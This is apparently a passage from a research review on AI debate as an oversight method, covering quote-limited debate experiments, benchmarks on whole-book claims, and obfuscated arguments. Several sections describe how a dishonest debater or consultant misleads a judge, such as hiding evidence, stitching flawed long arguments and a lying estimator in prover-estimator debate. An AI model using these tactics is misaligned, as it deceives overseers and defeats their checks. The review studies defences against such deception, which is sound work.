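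The method caught false claims when the tree contained a step that most people found implausible. Under the ordinary rule, nine false claims got through. In eight of those trees, participants had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because no sentence in the review stated it.

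Figurative language also caused problems. Two genuine quotes supported the claim that a film was about high-school activists, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". But the reviewer meant immature adults. Remarks in different parts of the review made this clear, such as a mention that one activist had a college degree, but the second expert could not fit enough of them into 200 characters.

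The ordinary rule also rejected 12 true claims. The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of these errors, and in six cases the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. One review has a paragraph about a woman named Ruth, who puts up with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. No single sentence gives much indication of how good the film is, but Ought's researchers considered the paragraph positive as a whole. Someone who rated its sentences one by one might well call it negative, since nearly everything it describes is unpleasant.

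Some of these failures happened because rebuttals had to be quotes. In Michael and colleagues' debates, an opponent could have written that nothing in the quotes showed pleasure at the political statement. Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals but had not tested them. The difficulty with Ruth would remain, because an opponent who can argue freely still has to convey the effect of a whole paragraph.

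The experiment is weak evidence about tone in general. Many of its claims concerned what a film or review said, not the reviewer's attitude. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the trees, and picked claims that suited trees of depth 2. The reviews were also short, about a page each.

### AI ratings of parts and wholes

If a text's tone is the sum of its sentences' tones, combined ratings of the sentences should match readers' ratings of the whole text. Mavillonio and colleagues asked 444 people to rate 588 financial news articles, with three readers for each article. They compared these ratings with those of FinBERT, a language model for financial text. Most articles were too long for FinBERT to process at once, so it rated each sentence separately. The combined sentence ratings matched the readers' label (positive, neutral or negative) for 66% to 68% of the articles, and seldom confused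 positive with negative. The rule used to combine the ratings made little difference, and the first ten sentences predicted readers' labels about as well as the whole article.

Weights matter more when a few sentences reveal the writer's position and the rest are background. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Count Evidence, Not Sentences*, studied social media posts of this kind. Their method gives each sentence a score of

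w × log(p/(1 − p)), with w = 1 − H(p)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to one of two positions given only the sentence. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when p is one half and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose a model reads ten passages of the hospital report. It assigns each of nine passages a 60% probability of indicating a favourable report, and the tenth a 95% probability of indicating a critical one. A majority vote gives favourable, 9 to 1. Averaging also gives favourable, because the mean probability of a critical report is 45.5%. With the new weights, the nine passages count for 0.03 each and the tenth for 0.71, and the total is about 2.0 towards critical.

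If the model's probabilities were accurate and the passages independent, it would be correct to add the logarithms without the weights w, and that sum is also favourable. Wu and colleagues use the weights because language models' probabilities are unreliable, especially near one half. A debater who says that nine mild compliments outweigh one devastating paragraph is therefore also making a claim about how far to trust weak evidence.

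Across five models and 8,358 posts in Chinese and English, this method was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best of three alternatives. Some results were:

| Model and subject | One label for the whole post | Majority vote of sentences | Weighted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, culture (Chinese) | 44.6% | 44.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, culture (Chinese) | 73.7% | 69.5% | 73.8% |
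| Qwen2.5-7B, society (English) | 73.5% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The larger Qwen model gained almost nothing from the weights on the same posts, so stronger models may not need them. Giving each sentence an equal vote was often worse than giving the whole post a single label.

Wu and colleagues also made the task easier by dropping posts on which their annotators had no stable majority and having an AI system rewrite ambiguous ones. Even so, on Chinese posts about the economy, every model scored below 50% with every method, despite having only two positions to choose from. The models and the annotators may have interpreted the positions differently, a problem that no choice of weights can fix.

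In an earlier comparison, *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models such as GPT-4 to place each sentence of 18 British party manifestos on a scale, then averaged the answers. With the best models, the averages correlated above 0.9 with experts' placements and were more accurate than a single rating of the whole manifesto. For 98 US senators, a single rating of each senator's 100 tweets together did about as well as averaging.

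The benchmarks may explain part of this difference. Experts had placed the manifestos by rating sentences, which favours a method that does the same, while the benchmark for the senators was how they voted. Le Mens and Gallego did not clearly recommend one method over the other. Averaging by sentence is still used, for example in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), which scores parties' environmental positions in the 2024 EU elections.

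A similar choice arises when newer models are used to check facts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four models on judging whether a reference text supported an answer. Judging the answer as a whole was 7 to 16 points more accurate than judging it piece by piece on one set of questions, but less accurate on another. Facts are easier to separate than attitudes, so piece-by-piece judging of tone probably needs testing on each kind of document. Good results on financial news and manifestos, which are mostly literal, are weak evidence that the method would work on a chapter like the one on surgery.

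### How far readers agree

Suppose 60 of 100 people who read the whole hospital report call it critical and the other 40 call it favourable. No debate can reach a verdict that more than 60 of them share, however well the debaters argue. We need to know how often readers agree with each other before we can blame a protocol for a wrong verdict on tone.

Readers can agree well on plain texts. Mavillonio and colleagues report that every reader's rating was less than one point from the average for its article, on a five-point scale. With three readers giving whole numbers, this would mean that at least two always chose the same number and the third was at most one point away, which is surprisingly strong agreement. They also report that ratings differed from their article's average by −0.07 on average, but such differences should cancel out exactly. The averages may therefore not be simple means,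 so the result is safer as a sign of good agreement than as a precise measure. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, likewise found high agreement on whether texts were positive or negative, both among 33 people and among several AI models, but poor agreement on sarcasm within both groups.

Äyräväinen and colleagues had 106 people label 252 sentences that other participants had written to be ambiguous, such as "I love apples, but Tom dislikes them". They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.59 among readers given minimal instructions and only 0.50 among those given detailed ones. On sarcastic sentences, it was about 0.5 for both groups.

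Detailed instructions therefore don't always have the effect that written criteria seemed to have on the models Fox and colleagues tested. The largest drops came on sentences with two speakers or two targets, where people without guidance already tended to choose the same label. Many participants with detailed instructions seem to have used simpler strategies of their own instead. Both groups said they lacked context.

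A week later, the same people labelled 72 of the sentences again. They repeated their own label 77% to 80% of the time overall, and 88% to 89% of the time for sentences with an explicit opinion. A judge who agreed with an honest debater's ratings 89% of the time would disagree with about seven of the 64, enough to erase the lead of six that made the hospital report favourable. On the first reading of tone, a debater should therefore claim a majority only when it is clear.

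Readers also disagree about themes. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), readers chose a topic for a single sentence or a longer passage. When they chose from ten broad topics, agreement was moderate for both (kappa 0.52). With a hundred narrower topics, kappa was 0.32 for sentences and 0.26 for passages. Agreement was lower for passages because readers often agreed that a single sentence had no clear topic, but chose different topics for the longer text.

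Two readers can disagree about a text's theme and both have good reasons. In *Tell, Don't Show* (2025), two annotators matched themes to passages from novels. One said at first that a military theme didn't fit a passage from *The Three Musketeers*, because the musketeers are private soldiers and not formally part of an army. The researchers accepted such disagreements as valid and told the annotators to follow their own intuition.

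The average of many readers' ratings is stable even when individual readers differ. Le Mens and Gallego had about 20 people rate each of 900 tweets by members of the US Congress on a left-to-right scale. When they randomly split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.92, after a standard correction for the smaller groups. A debate about what the average reader would say therefore has a definite answer that a survey can check.

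But the average may not describe any individual reader. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that people who label emotions in literary texts combine the categories differently, and warns that pooling their labels can produce a pattern that matches none of them. The study had only three annotators, so it doesn't show how common this is among readers in general.

For example, three people read the hospital report's chapters on nursing, catering and buildings. The first finds every chapter critical except nursing, the second every one except catering, and the third every one except buildings. Each chapter therefore gets the label "critical" from two of the three readers. If Alice says the report is critical throughout, the pooled labels support her, but all three readers would say she is wrong.

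## Inferences that depend on the whole document

A reader of the hospital report might conclude that the manager is responsible for the hospital's failings, even though no passage states this. The conclusion might rest on a few quotable facts, on dozens of weak hints, or on noticing that some passages change how strongly others count as evidence. A judge can check more of the reasoning in some of these cases than in others.

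### A chain of a few facts

Alice quotes passages 9, 30 and 52, which cover the manager's night rota, the nurse shared by two wards and the incidents at night. The judge can read all three and assess the reasoning that connects them, because he doesn't need the rest of the report to decide whether one nurse can safely look after two wards.

But Alice also assumes, without saying so, that nothing else in the report overturns her conclusion. This is an absence claim, and Bob refutes it by quoting passage 58, which says the regional board fixes staffing levels. Alice might then quote passage 61, which records that the board offered six more night nurses and the manager turned them down. The judge would then have changed his mind twice after five quotes, and whoever is ahead would still be assuming that no other passage overturns their conclusion.

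This premise is harder to test than the claim about fire safety, because Bob has to recognize that half a line about a regional board bears on the manager's responsibility. His silence is therefore weaker evidence for this premise than it would be for the claim about fire safety.

The judge can instead ask closed questions, such as whether the report says that someone else set the number of nurses, that the shortage lasted only a few nights, or that the incidents had another cause. Bob can search the report for each of these, but the questions cover only the objections that somebody has thought of.

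### Dozens of weak clues

Now suppose the report doesn't mention the rota, but 40 of the 64 passages each contain a slight hint that the manager is to blame, such as a ward sister who no longer bothers to report faults, or an alarm that staff logged as broken four times. Each hint is 1.1 times as likely to appear if the manager is to blame as if not. The other 24 passages are neutral.

If the judge starts at even odds and the hints are independent, eight of them raise the odds to about 2.1 to 1 (1.1⁸), or a probability of 68%. All 40 raise it to 98%. Alice can quote only eight passages, so she can't convey the strength of her case, even if Bob admits that every quote is fair.

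The debaters can settle how many hints there are by comparing labelled lists, as they did with complaints. They will find it harder to agree on how strong the evidence from one hint is. If the ratio is 1.05 instead of 1.1, all 40 hints together raise the judge's probability only to 88%, and nobody can tell those ratios apart by reading a single passage. The hints may also share a source. If the same ward sister is the source of all 40, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one.

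### Passages that change the value of others

Much of the evidence against the manager might come from the deputy manager. According to passage 3, the deputy showed the inspectors round and gave them the staffing records. In passage 20, he recalls warning the manager in person about the night shift on 4 May. But according to passage 51, the manager was abroad for the whole of May, and according to passage 44, the deputy has applied for the manager's job. Together, these passages give a reader reason to discount everything that rests on the deputy's word.

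As with the chapter on surgery, the judge can't rate each passage separately and add up the results. Bob can show the contradiction about May with two quotes, but to show how much of Alice's case depends on the deputy, he needs a count of the passages that rely on the deputy. If Bob adds that no independent witness confirms the deputy's story, he is making an absence claim, which Alice can refute with one quote. No passage settles how far the judge should discount the deputy's word. A few quotes also won't show that a narrator is unreliable if the only evidence is many small slips, none of them conclusive.

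### True and false claims about novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) measured how often claims about a long text require the whole text. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels. All but four of the novels were new, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Readers of each novel wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed in some detail. A model then read the whole book, about 98,600 words on average, and judged each claim separately. It got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

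Scoring by pairs exposes answers that are right by luck. In one example on the NoCha website, the true claim is that a character cannot work out which portal a key from Rona's wooden chest opens. A model rejected this claim, saying that the key did not come from the chest. It did not object to the same detail when it judged the false version.

New readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%). The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right, and Claude 3 Opus got 49.4%. None of the five open-weight models beat chance.

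For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book someone would need in order to decide. Karpinska and colleagues compared these labels with the scores of the proprietary models, which read whole books. They also tested GPT-4o on only the 5, 25 or 50 excerpts that best matched the claim's wording:

| Text needed | Share of pairs | Proprietary models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
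|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

Five excerpts come to about 1.4% of an average book, close to the 1.8% that two debaters could quote per round in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. With that much text, GPT-4o did no better than chance on pairs that need the whole book. The comparison is unfair to debate, because a debater who knows the book would choose better excerpts than a word search and would explain them. The top row is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 pairs.

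With five excerpts, GPT-4o rejected 90% of the false claims but accepted only 34% of the true ones, over all 1,001 pairs. It seems to have treated missing support as a reason to reject a claim, as the models that Min and colleagues tested often did.

Some of the errors that Karpinska and colleagues report match the three kinds of inference about the manager. In one novel, Emily has a baby, the baby grows up and has a daughter, Annie, and much later a man named John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Gemini Pro 1.5 rejected the claim that Emily had been pregnant with John's child because the book never says so outright. A debater could have quoted the passages that state these three facts.

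In another novel, a ghost plays music to cheer up the heroine, keeps her company and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. These small kindnesses add up to evidence that the ghost is benevolent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim, again because the text doesn't state it.

The last example is a murder mystery whose narrator says early on that the idea for his book would come from a drink with a certain man. The remark looks innocent until the man dies of poison. GPT-4o missed the hint and instead cited a bloody handprint in the prologue that has nothing to do with the murder. Two quotes would explain the remark to a judge, but only a debater who had connected them would know to show both.

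Models also gave bad reasons for correct answers. Three of the researchers checked explanations for seven books they had read and found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini Flash 1.5's. One explanation quoted a sentence that is not in the book, an error that quote-checking software would catch.

### What readers cite when they check a summary

Whereas NoCha used claims written for the test, *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied claims that AI systems made when summarising novels. Five models wrote 130 summaries of 26 recent books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. Fourteen people who had already read the books for pleasure marked each claim as faithful or not and quoted evidence. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours. Readers called 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus faithful, and 69% to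 78% of those by the other models.

Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. The book directly contradicted 37% of them, but for 50% the reader had to infer the contradiction. Several of the readers' reasons were absence claims. One summary claimed that a mother confronts a woman over a stolen manuscript, and the reader objected that she never does. Another described a character's admiration for a rival, and the reader replied that no part of the book shows any. Debate rules should require whoever defends a summary's claim like these to quote the scene, since the opponent has nothing to quote.

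Readers described the limits of quotation in their comments. One could tell at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", for example, but struggled to find a quote that proved it. Another could have used 20 or 30 quotes for a single general statement. A third wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Readers found nothing to cite for or against 107 claims.

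Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace the readers. The test used 723 claims about seven books, 69 of them unfaithful. The table gives F1 scores for each kind of claim, where 1 is perfect:

| Model and evidence | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no text | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, readers' quotes | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages found by word search | 0.78 | 0.25 |
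| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Quotes picked by readers who knew the book and had no wish to mislead helped GPT-4 Turbo less than the whole book did. The readers often quoted short fragments that make sense only in context, and they didn't write arguments to go with them. A debater trying to convince a blind judge would take more care to choose quotes that make sense on their own and to explain what they show. Even so, choosing quotes in good faith is clearly not enough to make them a substitute for the whole book.

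Both studies tested models from the first half of 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The human findings are less dated, because how much of a novel a claim depends on doesn't change with the model reading it.

Later work suggests that good results on ordinary fact-checking tests don't show that a model can judge claims that depend on a whole document. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined 24,100 records of a model's reasoning on nine such datasets and found that most claims require only finding the relevant statement, while few require combining several sentences. *CLIPPER* (2025) builds artificial claims about books to train models. It tested those models on NoCha and on 1,000 pairs of its own claims, half about single chapters and half about whole books, and describes NoCha's human-written claims as much harder.

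Two other benchmarks test related skills. In *ClaimDB* (2026), models check claims against large structured databases, and 17 of 30 scored below 55%. The best were GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all small models, so larger ones may do better. Fiction.liveBench, which Epoch AI describes, has 36 questions about events that stories imply but don't state. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

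### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater who can't quote the whole book can break her conclusion into many small claims and defend each one. A dishonest debater can exploit this by giving a long argument that contains a few fatal errors. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the errors are. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this as the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose in debates between people about physics.

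They illustrate it with a very large number known as RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number is the product of smaller ones, but nobody knows how to find those factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says the number has no factor below some value X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. If he picks one at random, his opponent splits that range into smaller ones, and the honest debater has the same problem again.

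The dishonest debater can also say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere, although she can't point to it. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it is probably flawed, and every step he checks seems sound. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would make a debate fail, because the honest debater could explain why testing a number is easier than factoring it. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

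In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything, even if she doesn't know which of them are false.

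Honest arguments can be just as long. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written about 30 claims and were less than half done, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to reach the right verdict. If an argument has 40 independent steps that must all hold, 99% confidence in each step gives 67% confidence in the conclusion, while 96% gives only 20%, and few judges can tell 96% from 99%.

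A text offers some protection, because Bob can look up any step that the report settles. If Alice says that the manager signed the March rota, he can read the passage about it. He has much less protection against a 40-step argument that the manager must have known how tired the nurses were, that knowing this created a duty to act, and so on. Someone who has read the whole report may be confident that the manager was not to blame and still be unable to say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would reveal whether it was wrong, either because it is short or because it would take many errors to make its conclusion false.

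### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, builds the argument. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. A debate has these steps:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability of a yes. The software draws a yes or a no with that probability. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
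2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, using a rule that everyone has accepted for getting from the subclaims to the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The software draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
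5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 for Bob's probability of that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between his ruling and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow each round, so a late mistake by Bob can outweigh what he gained earlier.

Suppose Alice falsely argues that the manager is to blame. Her argument has 40 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob puts the probability of her conclusion at 0. He then says exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each step is 97.5% likely to be true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4 of the debate.

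She now has to pick a step and say that 97.5% is too low. She gains 0.025 if the judge finds the step true and loses 0.975 if he finds it false. She picks a true step 39 times out of 40, so her average gain is zero, and Bob has beaten the argument without finding the flaw.

A problem arises when all 40 steps are true and Alice knows it, because Bob can still give the same estimates. His probability for the conclusion is then wrong by 100 percentage points, but his probability for each step is wrong by only 2.5, so Alice can win no more than 0.025 by exposing him.

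Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that these errors reverse the conclusion is at most ρε. Li and colleagues calculate the same ρ from fractional block sensitivity. The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

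If the protocol allows ρ = 4 and Alice splits her claim once, an honest Bob would leave her with a reward of 1/4², or 0.0625. Against the 40-step argument, a dishonest Bob reduces this to 0.025, so Bob does better by lying. Now suppose the argument consists of 40 true clues and would still hold if only 31 of them were true. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob must say that at least ten clues are false, which means giving each clue, on average, at least a 25% chance of being false. Alice picks the one he doubts most and wins at least 0.25.

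In general, an honest Alice with a stable argument expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. If she lies, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her below that on average over many questions, and the proof of this part doesn't need stability. The stability requirement therefore makes the protocol reject some true conclusions whose only available proof is unstable, but it doesn't make the protocol easier to deceive.

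### How stable an accumulation of clues is

Suppose the judge will blame the manager only if he is at least 95% sure. With clues worth 1.1 each and even odds at the start, he needs 31 of them. The value of ρ then depends on how many Alice has to spare:

| Argument | Errors that can overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 3 steps, all needed | 1 | 3 |
| Chain of 40 steps, all needed | 1 | 40 |
| 40 clues, 31 needed | 10 | 4 |
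| 32 clues, 31 needed | 2 | 16 |
| 40 clues, 31 needed, and none of the 64 passages overturns the conclusion | 1 | 68 |

Many weak clues can therefore make a more stable argument than a long chain of strong steps, if there are clearly more than enough clues. This helps with claims like the one about the benevolent ghost, where no single act of kindness matters much.

The proof has trouble with 40 clues for a different reason. Bob has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and 40 clues have about a trillion combinations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the number of subclaims per step to stay small. Alice could sort the clues into eight groups of five and claim that at least four hold in every group, which guarantees 32. But then a single group with fewer than four ruins the argument. This makes ρ 8 for the groups and 2.5 within each group, for a product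 of 20 instead of 4.

The later protocol by Li and colleagues suits this kind of claim better than prover-estimator debate. Bob only needs to see that the clues count equally and pick one at random, whereas in prover-estimator debate he must adapt to Alice's way of lying. The later protocol's guarantee also holds for each question separately, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average.

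Neither protocol protects against a bad rule. If each clue is worth 1.05, the judge needs 61 clues, and Alice's 40 fall well short even though all of them are true. They also fall short if they all come from one nurse. Stability limits the damage from false subclaims, but the debaters and the judge still have to agree on how strongly the true ones, taken together, support the conclusion.

The last row of the table shows the effect of the premise that nothing else in the report matters. Any of the 64 passages could overturn the conclusion, so the premise raises ρ from 4 to 68. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future protocols might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical steps and estimates for the rest. A debate about a text could divide the work in a similar way, with the estimator handling the 40 clues and an opponent testing the premise. The opponent would search the report and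 could quote what he finds.

Without that second part, the judge may never learn about passage 58. An estimator who has read it can give a low probability to the subclaim that the manager decided how many nurses worked at night, but under the rules he has no turn to quote it. The deputy's contradiction about May raises the same problem. Alice could include the deputy's honesty as a subclaim, which would raise ρ only from 4 to 5, but she has little reason to do so if she is trying to blame the manager. Bob needs a way to add that subclaim to her argument himself.

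## What experiments with quote-limited debate have tested

The main experiments with quote-limited debate take their questions from one reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 stories and articles, which average about 5,000 tokens. Professional writers read each text in full before writing questions about it. One group of people then answered the questions with no time limit, while another had 45 seconds per question to skim the text or search it for keywords. Half the questions count as hard, meaning that most people in the timed group did not answer them correctly. People with unlimited time got 89.1% of these right.

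Quotes may be able to settle a question that readers can't answer with a 45-second search. The answer may be in a single paragraph that is hard to find, and a debater who knows the story can quote it. High accuracy on hard QuALITY questions is therefore encouraging evidence about debate in general, but it is little evidence that debate can handle absence claims, counts, tone or distributed inference unless the questions are of those kinds.

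### Arguments that added nothing to the quotes

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read a story and argue for either a right or a wrong answer. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotes of up to 250 characters. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story during that time, so the debate was not strictly quote-limited.

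Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some saw the quotes and both arguments. Judges were most accurate when they saw the quotes without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. A quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The two arguments were also written independently, so if one writer had said that a story never mentions a robot, the other could not have replied by quoting the robot. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The 16 best judges from a pilot had up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw all the quotes but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments,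 they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The arguments again made no significant difference when the scoring encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

The arguments were not obviously bad, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average. They rated arguments for right answers higher than arguments for wrong ones.

One exchange from this experiment contains an absence claim. The question is what an alien ship carrying human captives mainly cares about. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer would have earned a bonus for convincing the judges, so she had a reason to quote any mention she could find. Instead she wrote that the masters were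 "likely bounty hunters from context clues".

Her failure to quote any mention of bounty hunters is good evidence that the story contains none. But she had also changed the question from whether the story mentions them, which is about absence, to whether it implies them, which is a matter of inference. The honest writer's claim doesn't answer the second question. The judges could also check the story themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight they would otherwise have given to her failure to quote a mention.

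### Debates between people with the story hidden

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. They used the hard questions about science fiction stories, and only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that those readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context, because a single quote could settle them. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. For comparison, the researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant and a person as the judge:

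| Format | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | New quotation per round (of 500 characters) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| Debate between AI systems | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap as large as the one between 84% and 74% would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or open to argument.

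Under the scoring rule, which penalizes extra rounds, a judge who gives each answer 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged more than this only in debates between people, so by this measure only those debates were worth the judge's time. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their own answer, with no penalty for length. A penalty would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

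On average, the judge in a debate between people saw only 3.5% of the story, or roughly 970 characters. The same share of the hospital report would be about two of its 64 passages, far too little to prove that a text never mentions something or to establish an exact count. Judges were right 84% of the time, so a few quotes must have been enough to largely settle their questions, or the judges must have given weight to claims without quotes. The results don't show how much each contributed.

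Removing the questions that need only a sentence or two doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones need the whole text. The next category up was "at least a long paragraph or two", which two debaters can easily cover in a few rounds. Readers judged at least a third of the text necessary in only 26.1% of their ratings of hard questions. These ratings are also unreliable, since Pang and colleagues report a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, which is barely better than chance.

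### Credit for claims that nobody refutes

Consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters did together. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have no reason to trust a consultant's unsupported claims, so the consultant has to supply evidence. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it, even if nobody has quoted anything to support it. If this is right, the judges were already using arguments from silence without being told to.

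The figures fit this explanation. New quotes made up about 40% of the text in consultancies between people and about 27% in debates. But debaters also use some of their words to answer each other, which would lower the share of quotes even if judges gave no weight to an opponent's silence. A better test would show judges the same unsupported claim and vary only whether the opponent had a chance to answer it. The researchers didn't run such a test or measure how often unrefuted claims were true.

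An unrefuted claim deserves credit only if the opponent would probably have found the evidence against it. The researchers' analysis of wrong verdicts suggests that even skilled debaters miss evidence. A single error could have several causes:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates between people | Consultancies with people |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
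| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misunderstood the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Answer depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Judge stopped right after changing his mind | 8% | 4% |
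| Right answer was only implicit in the text | 4% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

These percentages fit a total of 24 debates with wrong verdicts, so the 46% in the first row would be 11 debates. The researchers looked for causes only in debates with wrong verdicts, so the 46% doesn't imply that opponents show contrary evidence 54% of the time, and 54% shouldn't be used as d in the formula for silence. The 11 are 7% of all 154 debates, and honest debaters may have overlooked evidence in many others and still won. The missing evidence also wasn't necessarily a counter-quote to a particular claim. The analysis is a reason to think that d is below 1 for people debating a short story, but it can't supply a value.

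Michael and colleagues find the 46% encouraging, because better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes. In consultancy, the main cause of errors is dishonest experts hiding evidence, which should become more common as experts improve. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too. For absence claims, their optimism depends on whether better debaters search texts more thoroughly, which skill in arguing does not guarantee.

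In a third of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, he had stopped after one round or as soon as he changed his mind. The opponent then had no chance to answer the claim that decided the verdict, so his silence was not evidence that the claim was true. Judges were also overconfident when nearly certain. They were right only 88% of the time when they gave their answer a probability of 95% or more.

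### AI debaters and the value of quotes alone

Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

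The researchers also varied what the AI judge saw. The judge was most accurate with only quotes, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. They explain that free text of any kind made it easier to argue for the wrong answer. Judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues also did best with quotes and no arguments.

Quotes alone work so well on QuALITY that its questions are probably ones that quotes can answer. Arguments may be indispensable for claims that something is absent from a text, because a debater can make such claims only in their own words, but QuALITY is a poor test of this. In a survey after an early round of the experiment, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. Relying on quotes suited these stories, but with an absence claim it would favour whichever debater had something to quote.

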